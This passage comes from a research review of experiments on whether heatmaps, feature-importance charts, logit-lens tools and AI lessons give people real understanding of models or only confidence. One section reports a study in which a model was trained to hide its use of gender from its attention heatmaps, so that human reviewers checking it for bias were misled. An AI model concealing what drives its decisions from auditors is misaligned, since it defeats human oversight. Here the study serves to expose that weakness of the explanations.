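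The rating scale and the test also measured different things. A person who gives a rating of 4 claims to know which features matter more than others. They could be right and still be unable to tell whether an applicant's predicted risk was 41% to 60% or 61% to 80%. Low test scores therefore don't prove that a rating of 4 was too high, although they are strong evidence that a 6 or 7 was.

The moderated group is better evidence of an illusion of explanatory depth, because its average rating fell from 4.60 to 3.95 before anyone had seen a score. Chromik and colleagues believe the moderator's presence led people to think harder. These participants did spend longer on their written explanations, an average of 10.9 minutes compared with 6.7 online. But they may also have rated themselves more modestly because someone was watching, and the two groups came from different populations. The study had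 no group that rated its understanding twice without explaining anything, so part of the drop could have happened anyway, as Meyers and colleagues found in people who had explained nothing.

The most important omission is a control group that went through every stage without the coloured table. Without one, we cannot tell how much of participants' confidence or knowledge came from the explanations. The online group's ratings may have risen partly because participants had spent more time with the model. Participants' better-than-chance scores show that they knew something about its behaviour, but they could have learned it from the predictions alone or guessed that people with a poor credit history are riskier borrowers.

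If a group without explanations had scored as well but been less confident, the coloured table would be the likely source of the extra confidence. If that group had scored worse, some of the extra confidence would have been justified.

The procedure seems to have been useful, as 85% of the moderated group and 69% of the online group said it had helped them judge their own understanding. One participant said that repeating it would lead to a much better understanding.

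### Reading more than an explanation contains

Participants in the loan study might have done badly because they misread the coloured table, or because they read it correctly but drew conclusions it didn't support. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small et al., 2024) tested these two possibilities separately. Its 200 participants, 79% of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning algorithms, saw explanations of models that predicted a person's risk of disease. The models were simple enough for the explanations to be completely faithful, so any mistake was the reader's.

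Each participant saw four kinds of explanation:

- A bar chart of feature importance, showing how much each health measurement matters to the model overall.
- A decision surface, which is a map of how one person's prediction changes as two measurements vary.
- A counterfactual explanation, which states a small change in someone's measurements that would change the prediction.
- The model itself, as a diagram of a decision tree or as an equation with a table of its coefficients.

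For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation contained the answer to only one of them. For example, if glucose had the longest bar in the bar chart, participants could infer that it was the most important factor, but not whether a higher insulin level raised the predicted risk, because the bars show only the size of each effect, not its direction.

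On statements that could be judged from the explanations, 85% of participants were right with the decision surface, 68% with the bar chart, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the model itself. Participants did much worse on statements that could not be judged from the explanations. Their best result was with the counterfactual, where 39% correctly said that the answer was impossible to infer, compared with the 33% expected from picking one of the three answers at random. People who did well on the first kind of statement were no better at the second.

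Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations that are easy to understand are also easier to over-interpret, but the evidence is mixed. People over-interpreted the bar chart and the decision surface more than the counterfactual, which was harder to understand. But they also over-interpreted the model itself more than the counterfactual, although they found both hard to understand. In the main statistical analysis, people did not over-interpret the bar chart or the decision surface significantly more than the model itself. The evidence better supports the finding that people often drew unsupported conclusions from all four.

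Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. On statements that could be judged true or false from the explanation, those who were right were more confident than those who were wrong. On the others, people who wrongly chose true or false were more confident than those who recognised that they couldn't tell. This difference was significant for the bar chart and the model itself, but not for the decision surface or the counterfactual.

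The answer options may explain part of this pattern. "Cannot infer" was the correct answer to every statement of the second kind, so some people may have answered correctly because they were unsure, not because they had noticed a limit to the explanation. This doesn't explain why so many others confidently chose true or false.

### Attention heatmaps and loss curves

Neither experiment used an attention heatmap or a loss curve. Chromik and colleagues say it is uncertain whether their results apply to images or text, or to experts such as doctors. No known study has repeated their full procedure with a chatbot. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that illusions of deeper understanding will grow as AI makes information easier to get, because people may mistake what they can look up for what they know. This is a plausible prediction, not a measurement of what chatbot users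 understand.

The results on over-reading probably apply best to attention heatmaps. Like a feature-importance bar chart, a heatmap shows how large a number is but not whether the word counted for or against the answer. Readers of the bar chart often supplied the direction themselves, and viewers of a heatmap may do the same. A heatmap also leaves out more than the bar chart does, so viewers have more to fill in.

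It is harder to say whether heatmaps would produce the same overconfidence as the loan table. Shapley values add up to the model's prediction, so participants had reliable numbers to learn from. Attention weights have no such connection to the output, so people who study them might do worse on a similar test. But they might also be less confident, because a grid of word fragments is less familiar than a spreadsheet of loan applications, and some may realise that they can't make sense of it.

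Loss curves are even less like the loan table. Someone who reads that the loss has fallen to 0.09 has learned a fact, and Rozenblit and Keil found that people judge their knowledge of facts fairly well. A curve also has no named parts that a viewer could mistake for a mechanism. Any illusion would have to be about what the model learned as the loss fell. Researchers could test for one by showing people the loss curve of a handwritten-digit classifier, asking how well they understand what the classifier has learned, and then having them predict which digits it confuses. A second group would make the same predictions after seeing only sample images and the final accuracy.

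## What people conclude from heatmaps and feature-importance charts

Someone who reads a heatmap correctly can still come away with a false belief about the model. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, using models that read a short biography and predicted whether its subject was a surgeon or another kind of physician. More than 80% of the surgeons in the data were men. The researchers also discarded nine in ten of the female surgeons and male non-surgeons, which made words like "she" and "Mr" useful clues. Their LSTM, which had a single attention layer, was right 96.4% of the time with the gendered words and 93.3% without them.

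They then trained a version that gave gendered words almost no attention. This version was as accurate as the original, so it evidently still used gender, but its heatmaps no longer highlighted words like "Ms".

Three graduate students who knew nothing about the research looked at 50 biographies from each model, along with its predictions and attention heatmaps. For each biography, they judged whether gender had influenced the prediction. After each set of 50, they rated from 1 to 4 how well the highlighted words captured what drove the model's predictions. A third set of heatmaps came from an adversarial model of the kind Wiegreffe and Pinter trained to attend to different words from the original.

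| Source of the heatmaps | Predictions that students thought gender had influenced | Rating of the highlights (1–4) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66% | 3.00 |
| Model trained to ignore gendered words in its attention | 0% | 2.67 |
| Adversarial model | 0% | 1.00 |

The adversarial model usually put all its attention on one uninformative word, and the students gave its heatmaps the lowest possible rating. The second model's heatmaps still highlighted relevant words such as "medicine", and the students rated them almost as highly as the original's. The students could tell when a heatmap made no sense, but not when a plausible one left out something important.

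With three raters, the gap between 3.00 and 2.67 is one point from one person. Students who answered "no" were agreeing only that they had "no reason to suspect" gender, which is weaker than believing that it played no part. No one judged the predictions without a heatmap, so the altered heatmaps may have removed a suspicion or merely failed to raise one. Either way, someone checking a hiring model for bias would probably see nothing wrong and move on.

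### How readers judge a shaded word

The students probably read the shading roughly as intended. Larger experiments have found that a reader's impression of a single word also depends on things other than its shade.

In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short reviews, such as "Great Service, Thanks Don". The background colour of each word supposedly showed its importance to a model that judges sentiment. For one word in each review, participants rated its importance to the model from 1 to 7. The shades were random, so the researchers could separate the effect of a word's shade from the effects of its other properties.

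Shorter words got lower ratings than longer ones with the same shade, perhaps because their coloured area is smaller. Ratings also varied with capital letters, the word's grammatical role and how far the participant had got through the experiment. Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings, which is easier to defend because a reader who knows that the model judges sentiment has some reason to expect "great" to matter. It is hard to think of a similar justification for the effect of word length, which also appeared in a German version of the study and in one where the shades came from a real attribution method.

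Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, found the word-length effect again with 100 new participants and sentences from Wikipedia, but it was much weaker than the effect of shade. In their first experiment, the F statistic, which measures how strongly the data support an effect, was 581 for shade and 16 for word length. So people judged words mostly by their shade, though other features somewhat distorted their judgments.

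The shading of neighbouring words caused some of that distortion. When the shades were random, a dark "New" could make "York" seem more important in a phrase like "New York", while a dark neighbour outside the phrase made a word seem less important. But when the shades came from Shapley values, the effects within phrases came from the word on the right. Neighbours seem to matter, but nobody can yet reliably say in which direction. Heatmaps of chatbots often split words into fragments, which may make the problem worse, although these experiments shaded only whole words.

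Schuff and colleagues also replaced the shading with bar charts, and word length no longer affected the ratings. People may not want this fix, though it looks easy.

### Medical experts who were unimpressed

In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) tested attention heatmaps with five medical experts who worked on Epistemonikos, a non-profit database of medical evidence. The experts were classifying research articles, and a transformer predicted each article's type, such as systematic review or randomised trial, very accurately (F1 of 0.97). The experts saw the abstract either as plain text or with attention weights shown as background shading, text brightness or a bar under each word. The weights were averaged over the heads of the last layer.

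Each expert classified 200 articles. After each one, they rated how helpful the highlighted words and the model's predicted probability had been, on a scale from 1 to 5. The highlights scored low, with averages from 1.57 to 2.58 in the comparisons that Carvallo and colleagues report, depending on the type of article and the style of highlighting. The probability averaged above 4 for every type of article.

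Bars got the lowest ratings. On systematic reviews, for instance, they averaged 1.75, compared with 2.58 for background shading. The experts also found bars the most frustrating, with a score of 49.4, against 30.3 for background shading and 27.8 for plain text. Yet bars are easier to compare precisely than shades of colour, and bar charts had removed the word-length effect in Schuff and colleagues' experiment. A designer who relies on what users say they like may therefore choose a display that they read less accurately, although the two experiments used different kinds of bar and neither group of participants did the other's task.

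These results count against the idea that heatmaps always impress people. But the 1,000 ratings came from only five experts, so they represent far fewer than 1,000 independent opinions. The experts rated how much the highlights helped them classify an article, which they could do by reading the abstract. Carvallo and colleagues didn't ask them what the highlights revealed about the model or test whether they could predict its answers. A doctor might find the highlights useless for classifying articles and still believe that they show how the model made its decision. A probability can help someone decide which articles to check again, but it doesn't explain the model's answer.

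### Data scientists and planted errors

Training in machine learning offers some protection against misreading these displays, but less than one might expect. Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied 11 data scientists at a large technology company in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020). Each received US census data from 1994, a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and charts explaining the model. Six used a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate effect for each feature, so a chart can show each effect exactly. The other five used SHAP, a software package that calculates Shapley values, with a more complicated model.

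The researchers had planted errors in the data. For 10% of the high earners, they replaced the person's age with 38, the average, as careless analysts sometimes do when ages are missing. This made predicted income spike at 38 in the charts. Only four of the 11 questioned the spike. One wrote: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran statistical tests on the same faulty data, found that they agreed with the chart, and reported maximum confidence.

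Participants noticed an average of 2.5 of the six problems the researchers were looking for, even though any expression of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing. They rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

The charts accurately showed that the model predicted higher incomes for 38-year-olds. Participants took this as a sign that the model was right about the world, so a more faithful explanation would not have prevented their mistake about age.

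Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning, using the same data and tools, and asked them to describe what each chart's axes represented. Only 5.6% accurately described the score axis on the charts for single predictions, and 1.9% did so for each of the other two types of chart. About half misunderstood the score completely, often mistaking it for the model's prediction. Many others just repeated the axis label. Some of these may have understood more than they bothered to write in an online survey, so the share who understood the score could be somewhat higher.

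Participants who were more confident did tend to score higher on multiple-choice questions about the charts (a correlation of 0.49). Those with more experience read the charts better and were less willing to put the model into use. These patterns come from exploratory analyses, and there were clear exceptions. One participant with four years' experience saw no "red flags" in charts that the researchers had deliberately scrambled, while another with two months' experience was worried by the spike in the late thirties.

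### Settling for a good-enough answer

People with limited time and attention often accept the first answer that seems good enough, which psychologists call satisficing. A clear chart could encourage this by giving people a plausible answer early, so that they stop looking. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, tested this idea on 119 machine-learning practitioners.

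Participants answered five multiple-choice questions about a model trained on the same census data, again with planted errors. One group had no built-in explanations and had to write or find code to produce its own. Two groups had ready-made charts from a GAM or SHAP, and two had interactive tools that included similar charts. Everyone could open one hint per question.

| Group | Minutes spent on the questions | Hints opened (out of 5) | Correct answers |
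|---|---|---|---|
| No built-in explanations | 19.7 | 3.1 | 59% |
| GAM charts | 3.9 | 1.4 | 44% |
| SHAP charts | 4.6 | 1.5 | 42% |
| Interactive tool with a GAM | 3.3 | 3.2 | 41% |
| Interactive tool with SHAP | 4.6 | 3.5 | 42% |

The first group was bound to take longer because it had more work to do, but its higher accuracy is more surprising. Some of the hints contained charts that the other groups had from the start, so the first group had some explanations too, and the hints may have helped it. But the groups with interactive tools opened just as many hints and did no better than those with ordinary charts, so hints alone can't explain the first group's lead.

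It is less clear that satisficing was the cause. Two of the five options for each question counted as correct, so guessing would average 40%, and the groups with explanations did little better than that. The researchers had written three of the five options to look plausible, so guessing would land on a plausible option 60% of the time. These groups chose one 55–65% of the time. They may have settled for whatever the charts seemed to suggest, as Kaur and colleagues believe, or many of them may have hurried through the questions.

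Participants without built-in explanations reported less confidence in their answers and tools, and were less inclined to recommend the model for real use. Kaur and colleagues present these ratings as descriptive statistics, without a planned significance test. Even so, this may be the closest any of these experiments comes to showing false understanding, because the groups with explanations were more confident but scored worse.

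### Trust and reliance

The evidence is mixed on whether such displays make people trust a model. In the survey of 197 people, some participants saw charts on which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. They rated these explanations about as reasonable as other participants rated the real ones, and were about as willing to deploy the model. Overall, roughly two-thirds of participants leaned towards deploying it, although many of them had doubts about whether it was reasonable.

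But the scrambled charts did lower participants' confidence in the model. Kaur and colleagues find this reassuring because it means people were responding to what the charts showed, not just to the presence of a chart. It is only partly reassuring, since the researchers had changed the charts but not the models, so participants who became suspicious of the model had probably believed a false chart.

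Other results suggest little or no effect on trust. The 11 data scientists' average trust in the tools was 3.7 before they used them and 3.9 afterwards, though a study this small could easily miss a real change. Kaur and colleagues also describe an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, in which seeing how a model worked did not make people more willing to follow its predictions overall. It did make them more likely to follow the model when it was wrong, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

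Bansal and colleagues, cited in Kaur and colleagues' 2024 paper, found that people treated the existence of an explanation as a sign that the model was accurate. By contrast, the five medical experts saw the same kind of attention highlights for hundreds of articles and still found them unhelpful. The experts may have reacted differently because they could easily check each answer themselves, but no experiment has tested this directly.

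### Liking a heatmap and learning from it

Researchers who develop new heatmap methods often ask people which heatmap they prefer. In *MorphoSHAP*, Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026) also gave people a task, and the methods ranked differently on preference and task performance. Their own method divides a photograph into shapes and gives each shape a Shapley value. The 43 participants first saw a heatmap and only the part of the photograph that it ranked highest, and tried to identify the object from a list. They then saw the whole photograph, the correct label and heatmaps from four methods, and chose the clearest and most accurate explanation. The table shows three of the methods.

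| Method | Share of preferences | Objects identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| MorphoSHAP | 60.1% | 89.7% |
| ShapBPT | 24.6% | 85.6% |
| GradCAM | 15.2% | 91.7% |

With only about 240 trials per method, the two-point difference in accuracy between MorphoSHAP and GradCAM could easily be chance. One method's heatmaps were 45 points more popular, though they were no better at helping people recognise the object.

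The paper calls the identification task forward simulation, but participants only had to name the object in the photograph, not predict the model's answer. If the visible part contains a dog's face, most people will say "dog", even if the model relied on the grass or mistook the dog for a wolf. A high score means that the heatmap highlighted something people recognise, so the task tests plausibility.

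Prabhakaran and colleagues measured faithfulness separately, by deleting the highest-ranked pixels first and tracking the model's confidence. On everyday photographs, the average score was 0.126 for MorphoSHAP and 0.253 for GradCAM, where lower is better. MorphoSHAP, the more popular heatmap, was therefore also more faithful by this measure. Participants could not have known this, because they never saw how the model responded to changes in the image.

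*Disentangling Hallucinations* (Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues, 2026) studies heatmaps from models that connect images with text. A heatmap for the word "sheep" may light up on a photograph of a horse and a dog, because the model's vectors for related words overlap. The paper's correction removes the part of a word's vector that is shared with related words before drawing the heatmap.

They showed 200 people heatmaps, some corrected and some not, of photographs containing at least two objects. Without knowing which word had produced each heatmap, participants said which of two objects the model was focusing on, or neither, and rated their confidence. After learning the right answer, they rated how well the heatmap helped them understand it. The correction significantly improved accuracy, confidence and this final rating, and the gains were similar for people with different levels of AI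 expertise.

Here confidence and accuracy rose together, as they should when a display improves. But participants got credit for identifying the word the researchers had entered, or for recognising that the object wasn't in the photograph. A program that drew a red patch around the named object without using the model would have let them get every answer right. Bilgiç and colleagues' separate deletion and insertion tests on one model suggest that the correction made some heatmaps more faithful. On a combined score where higher is better, GradCAM improved from 3.96 to 5.08, while another method, LeGrad, barely changed (6.60 to 6.59).

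Participants' answers can't show whether they understood the model any better. The researchers could have tested this by covering the horse in a new photograph and asking people to predict the model's answer.

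## Whether interactive tools and lessons improve understanding or only confidence

Three recent experiments on teaching AI to the public collected test scores and self-ratings, so people's confidence can be compared with what they knew. Each involved an interactive tool, a remedy designers often recommend for shallow understanding.

### A tool, a blog post and a video

Cho and colleagues recruited people online who wanted to learn how text-generating AI works and said they didn't yet understand it. They randomly assigned each person to Transformer Explainer, an illustrated blog post about GPT-2, or a popular video series by the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown. They cut irrelevant material from the blog post and the videos so that each of the three would take about 30 minutes. Participants then took a seven-question multiple-choice quiz from memory. They also rated their understanding of six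 topics, such as attention, from 1 to 5.

The final sample was 90 people, of whom 30 used the tool, 30 read the blog and 30 watched the video. Tool users answered 73.3% of the questions correctly, significantly more than either of the other groups. They also rated their understanding higher than the blog readers did. Video viewers rated their understanding about as highly as tool users did, but scored as low as the blog readers. One viewer who gave a rating of 4 out of 5 said, "When I got to the quiz, I didn't really remember the details." Cho and colleagues suggest that a smooth narrative can make people feel they understand something without helping them recall it.

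Tool users did well on some topics where they had something to manipulate. The tool has a slider for temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks the next token, and its users beat the blog readers on the question about such settings. On attention, their lead over both groups was just short of statistical significance. They did comparatively badly on feed-forward layers, the only topic without interactive elements of its own, and they rated their understanding of that topic lower, in line with their results.

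Whether the video viewers were overconfident depends partly on which rating one uses. Participants also rated their agreement with "I feel confident that I can explain the basics of a Transformer", and here the video viewers were significantly less confident than the tool users. They may have felt that they had followed each topic but suspected that they couldn't explain it to anyone else.

The study also didn't test participants beforehand, and it excluded 38 of the original 128, mostly for signs that they hadn't engaged with the material or the quiz. Excluding them was sensible, but it can leave groups that differ in ways random assignment would have prevented. The significance tests could detect only an advantage for the tool. Testing for a difference in either direction would double the p-values from 0.021 to 0.042, still below the usual threshold of 0.05.

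### Rising ratings and falling scores

*Thinking Like a Scientist* (Zhao, Michal and colleagues, 2025) tested 605 people on four topics: language models, fairness, diversity and how datasets shape AI. For each topic, one group used an interactive article, another read the same article as a PDF, and a third group had no tutorial. The interactive article on language models let people hide a word in a sentence, see which words a model would put there, and watch the suggestions change as they edited the rest of the sentence.

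On the language-model topic, test scores fell in all three groups, but average self-rated AI literacy rose. It rose from 3.56 to 3.77 out of 5 with the interactive article, by 0.15 with the PDF, and by 0.08 without a tutorial, though the last increase was not statistically significant. There are two reasons to doubt that people became more confident as they became less competent, even though these results seem to show it.

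Scores also fell among people who had no tutorial, so the tutorials probably didn't cause the drop. Zhao and colleagues used different questions before and after the tutorials. The first test was about a model for summarising scientific papers that its developer withdrew after three days, and the second was about a lawyer who uses ChatGPT to draft a legal brief. If the lawyer questions were harder, scores could have fallen even among people who had learned something. On questions about datasets, the group without a tutorial improved from 0.46 to 0.58, perhaps because the second set was easier.

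The other reason is that the ratings covered AI in general. They came from 18 statements such as "I can operate AI applications in everyday life", and someone could agree with these more strongly without claiming to know how a language model works. The test didn't measure that knowledge either, since it asked people to spot risks and choose safeguards. A participant might have learned a lot about how models fill in missing words without scoring any higher.

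It is also unclear whether interactivity made people more confident. When Zhao and colleagues pooled all four topics and adjusted for people's initial ratings, the groups' final ratings did not differ significantly. The groups' test scores also did not differ significantly.

### The logit lens

The third experiment compared Transformer Explainer with PatchLens, a newer browser-based tool that Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) designed to show how a model arrives at a particular answer. PatchLens is built around a technique called the logit lens.

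A transformer normally calculates next-token probabilities only after its last layer. It multiplies the vector at a position by a large table of parameters, which produces a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same step to vectors from earlier layers. Leaving aside some rescaling, the calculation is

p = softmax(Wh)

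where h is the vector after the chosen layer and W is the table that the model uses at the end.

Suppose the vocabulary has only two words and each vector has two entries, the scores for "Rome" and "Paris", in that order. If the vector after a middle layer is (0.5, 1.5), the logit lens gives "Paris" a probability of 73%. If the vector after the last layer is (3, 1), the model gives "Rome" a probability of 88%. The model never uses the middle vector to choose a word. It passes the vector to later layers, which may use information in it that the final table doesn't pick up. The two percentages therefore don't show that the model first believed the answer was Paris and then changed its mind, as a viewer might conclude. Lincroft and colleagues warn that later layers may overwrite a top-ranked token, and that information the model relies on may not appear among the top tokens.

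PatchLens displays the results as a grid, with a row for each token of the prompt and a column for each layer. Each cell contains the most probable word, and darker shading means a higher probability. The grid is also a heatmap, but of word probabilities instead of attention weights.

Users can also drag a cell from one prompt's grid to another's to perform activation patching, which copies an internal value from one run into another. With landmark prompts like those Makelov and colleagues used to explain the method, dragging the layer-20 cell for "Tower" from the Eiffel Tower prompt into the Colosseum prompt changes Llama-3.1-70B's answer from "Rome" to "Paris". The logit lens had ranked "France" first in that cell and "Paris" only third, so someone who read only the top word would have expected a different result.

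### The most confident students

Before building PatchLens, the team taught the logit lens to 13 philosophy graduate students with no background in machine-learning research. One student gave a model the pattern "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". In several middle layers "steward" ranked highly, before "co", presumably the start of "copilot", became the top prediction. The student was intrigued but "not sure how I could use this to draw firm conclusions" about the model in general, and a single prompt doesn't support such conclusions.

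After the workshop, some students were more confident that they could explain how a model generates text, and others, who had been the most confident beforehand, were less so. One reported being "more aware of how confused I am". Lincroft and colleagues interpret this as better calibration, because the same students were making competent observations. They may be right, but they relied on surveys and field notes and had no test scores to compare with the students' confidence, and people who start near the top of a scale have more room to fall.

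### PatchLens against Transformer Explainer

In the main study, 61 people with no formal background in AI used one of the two tools with its built-in tutorial. They then answered 13 multiple-choice questions and rated how well they could explain nine topics, such as how a model produces text one token at a time.

| Measure | PatchLens (32 people) | Transformer Explainer (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
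| Average self-rating (out of 5) | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| Questions answered correctly | 57% | 67% |
| Median mental demand (out of 10) | 7 | 8 |
| People who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 | 1 |

PatchLens users rated themselves slightly higher but answered about 1.2 fewer questions correctly. If the difference in scores is real, these users resemble the video viewers in Cho and colleagues' experiment. It may not be real, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.8 fewer correct answers to 0.3 more. When the researchers put back six people they had excluded, the gap shrank to about 0.5 questions. One question depended on the term "weights", which Transformer Explainer uses and the PatchLens tutorial doesn't. Without that question, the gap was 0.9.

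The Transformer Explainer group was also more interested in learning about AI from the start. Lincroft and colleagues therefore call the knowledge comparison inconclusive. The apparent overconfidence of the PatchLens users is at least as uncertain, because it depends on the gap in scores.

Self-ratings had a correlation of 0.44 with total quiz scores among PatchLens users and 0.52 among Transformer Explainer users, so people who felt they understood more tended to score higher. Whether participants knew which topics they had understood is less clear, because 15 of the 61 gave all nine topics the same rating. Participants also rated themselves just after the quiz, which may have made them more realistic than someone who uses such a tool without taking a test.

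People can also find a display awkward and still do well on questions about a tool. In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026), 18 computer-science undergraduates tried three displays of a language model's workings. A feature-attribution heatmap got the lowest rating for ease of use, a median of 3 out of 5, but comprehension scores were high across the three displays, at 98% for students with intermediate experience of language models. Because nearly everyone answered correctly, though, the scores can't show much about who was overconfident.

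### Testing people straight away

A quiz gives people evidence they wouldn't otherwise have about how well they understand. In Chromik and colleagues' loan experiment, online participants lowered their self-ratings more after seeing their test results than after writing an explanation. Several video viewers in Cho and colleagues' study asked for the videos to include quizzes or activities.

Such quizzes do help people learn. *Interpolated Retrieval of Relevant Material, Not Irrelevant Material, Enhances New Learning* describes two experiments, one in a laboratory and one online, in which questions during a video lecture improved learning of the material that followed. Recalling something unrelated, such as a family holiday, did not help. *Enhancing workplace digital learning by use of the science of learning* reports that questions in training videos also improved learning of material the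 questions hadn't covered. But a quiz will reduce overconfidence only if it raises people's knowledge more than their confidence.

*Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) compared confidence and learning more directly, among students who used a chatbot to study. With an ordinary chatbot, students thought they understood the material well but had the lowest measured learning. Guided hints produced the largest learning gains, but perceived and actual understanding were closest when students explained the material to their future selves, which they found more demanding.

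The choice of test questions also matters. In *Perceived System Predictability* (2026), people felt about equally able to predict a system across noise levels, even as their predictions got worse. The system judged whether sentences were positive or negative, and the researchers suspect that participants relied on their own opinion of each sentence. Participants could not have done this in the study's second task, which involved sorting shapes into fictional categories. If the researchers are right, a test of whether someone understands a heatmap should include cases where the model's answer differs from the one a sensible person would give.

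### Predicting before seeing the answer

Someone who sees a model's answer and its heatmap together can easily feel that they would have guessed the answer. Asking them to predict the answer before they see it removes that benefit of hindsight.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, with and without an explanation written by a language model. The explanations raised average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. If the researchers had measured only confidence, the explanations would have seemed very helpful. Measuring accuracy would not correct the participants' own false confidence unless someone also told them how many predictions they got wrong.

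Answering a question yourself before seeing the AI's answer may not protect you from a persuasive explanation. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation, which made them more confident but no more accurate. When the AI disagreed with them, their odds of switching were 42% lower for each extra point of confidence in their own answer. Keeping their own answer didn't always help them. After seeing the AI's answers, they were right 49.8% of the time, although the researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time.

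Questions asked in advance may also help simply by keeping people's attention. *Interpolated testing and content pretesting as interventions to reduce task-unrelated thoughts* cites several laboratory studies in which students' minds wandered less during a video lecture if they had answered questions about its content beforehand. Before showing a heatmap, a presenter could similarly ask the audience which words they expect to matter and what they think the model will answer if those words are deleted.

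### Stating the limits beside the result

Lincroft and colleagues put notes on what each technique can't show next to the relevant part of PatchLens, because they expected people to overlook caveats placed elsewhere. This is sensible, but their study couldn't test it, since every PatchLens user had the same notes. They say the tool only partly meets this aim. When they converted self-ratings to percentages, PatchLens users' ratings exceeded their accuracy on six of the nine topics, though the conversion is rough.

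Better evidence comes from a related method that gives people reasons to doubt an answer as well as reasons to accept it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) compared several ways of explaining an AI's solution to a problem. People who knew something about the problem but weren't confident of solving it performed best, and trusted wrong answers least, when they saw arguments for and against the solution. Of the explanations, a summary of the AI's reasoning helped this group least. People who could solve the problem themselves did best with no explanation.

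A heatmap's caption could apply the same idea by giving a fact that counts against the obvious reading. For an attention heatmap of a photograph with a dog and a cat, the caption could include the fact that the map would be identical if the viewer had asked about the cat instead. This is more informative than a warning to interpret the image with caution.

General appeals for scepticism have a mixed record. The German research centre TRR 318 summarises two experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau, in which people classified images with help from an AI whose advice got steadily worse. Urging them to be sceptical didn't improve their performance and tended to harm it. However, *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) cites work by Bo and colleagues in which reminders to verify an AI's output reduced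 both excessive and insufficient reliance. It also cites Chiang and Yin, who found that people relied less on bad advice after a short warning that the AI performs worse on unfamiliar data, which told them when to be suspicious.

### Intervening instead of only looking

Cho and colleagues think intervening on a model improves people's calibration, because those who change an input or a setting find out immediately whether they were right about its effect. Their results are compatible with this, but Transformer Explainer also differs from a video in its pace, layout and step-by-step guide, any of which could explain the higher scores.

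PatchLens also lets people change the model's internal values, and its users were much more inclined to experiment. Many adapted questions from the tutorial. For example, the tutorial shows that a model has no memory beyond its prompt by having it complete a sentence about a favourite colour that the user supposedly mentioned earlier, and one participant tried the same thing with a favourite pet. Yet PatchLens users didn't score higher on the quiz. The quiz may have covered the wrong things, because it had to be fair to people who had never changed a model's internal values. Having both groups predict the effect of a new change to the model would have tested more directly what people learn from intervening.

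Interventions can also create misunderstandings. A patch that leaves the answer unchanged is informative to a researcher, but a beginner can't tell that result from one caused by a badly chosen prompt or a broken tool. A successful patch applies to only one layer, one position and one pair of prompts, but someone who turns "Rome" into "Paris" with a single drag might easily believe they have found where the model stores the Eiffel Tower's location. Researchers would repeat the patch across many layers, positions and prompts before claiming this, and PatchLens doesn't offer a way to run these repeats.

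People's sense of how much they have learned is a poor guide to whether an active method works. According to *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, medical students felt they had learned more from active sessions than from lectures, but undergraduates in an earlier study by Deslauriers and colleagues felt they had learned less from active classes.

### Four minutes of reading

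Lessons about AI could in principle correct false confidence more broadly than improving any one display. Puppart and Aru tested a lesson with 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. The lesson explained that ChatGPT predicts the next token, described its limitations with screenshots of real mistakes, and gave advice on using it. Students took an average of 4.3 minutes to read it. A control group read only a brief general introduction.

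Each student then attempted eight maths puzzles, each with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution, and decided whether to use that solution. Four of the solutions were wrong. The last row of the table is calculated from the two rows above it.

| Decision | Read the lesson (19 students) | Read the introduction (17 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a wrong solution | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Ignored a correct solution | 36.8% | 19.1% |
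| Made the right choice overall | 57.2% | 62.5% |

The increase in ignoring correct solutions was statistically significant, but the difference in accepting wrong ones was not. The lesson seems to have made students more reluctant to use ChatGPT, but not better at telling its correct answers from its wrong ones. In one puzzle, 19 of the 36 students accepted an obviously wrong ChatGPT solution that gave an object a weight of −200 grams.

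Students who read the lesson still felt better informed about how ChatGPT works than the control group did (3.37 against 2.77 out of 4). They may have been right, since Puppart and Aru didn't test their knowledge. But knowing that a model predicts the next token doesn't help much with checking a particular calculation. The study had only 36 students, so it could also have missed a modest improvement. Puppart and Aru cite an earlier experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text did reduce over-reliance on AI.

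Knowing more about AI doesn't guarantee better self-assessment either. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* summarises research in which people who used ChatGPT overestimated their performance, and more AI-literate users overestimated theirs by a larger margin.

### Two hours of practice

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) reports more success with a two-hour workshop at a French school. The students, aged 13 to 15, learned how language models produce text and why fluent answers can be wrong. Working in small groups with a given goal and prompt, they predicted whether the prompt would get a satisfactory answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary. The workshop therefore combined prediction, immediate feedback and intervention, although students changed only the prompt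 and never looked inside the model.

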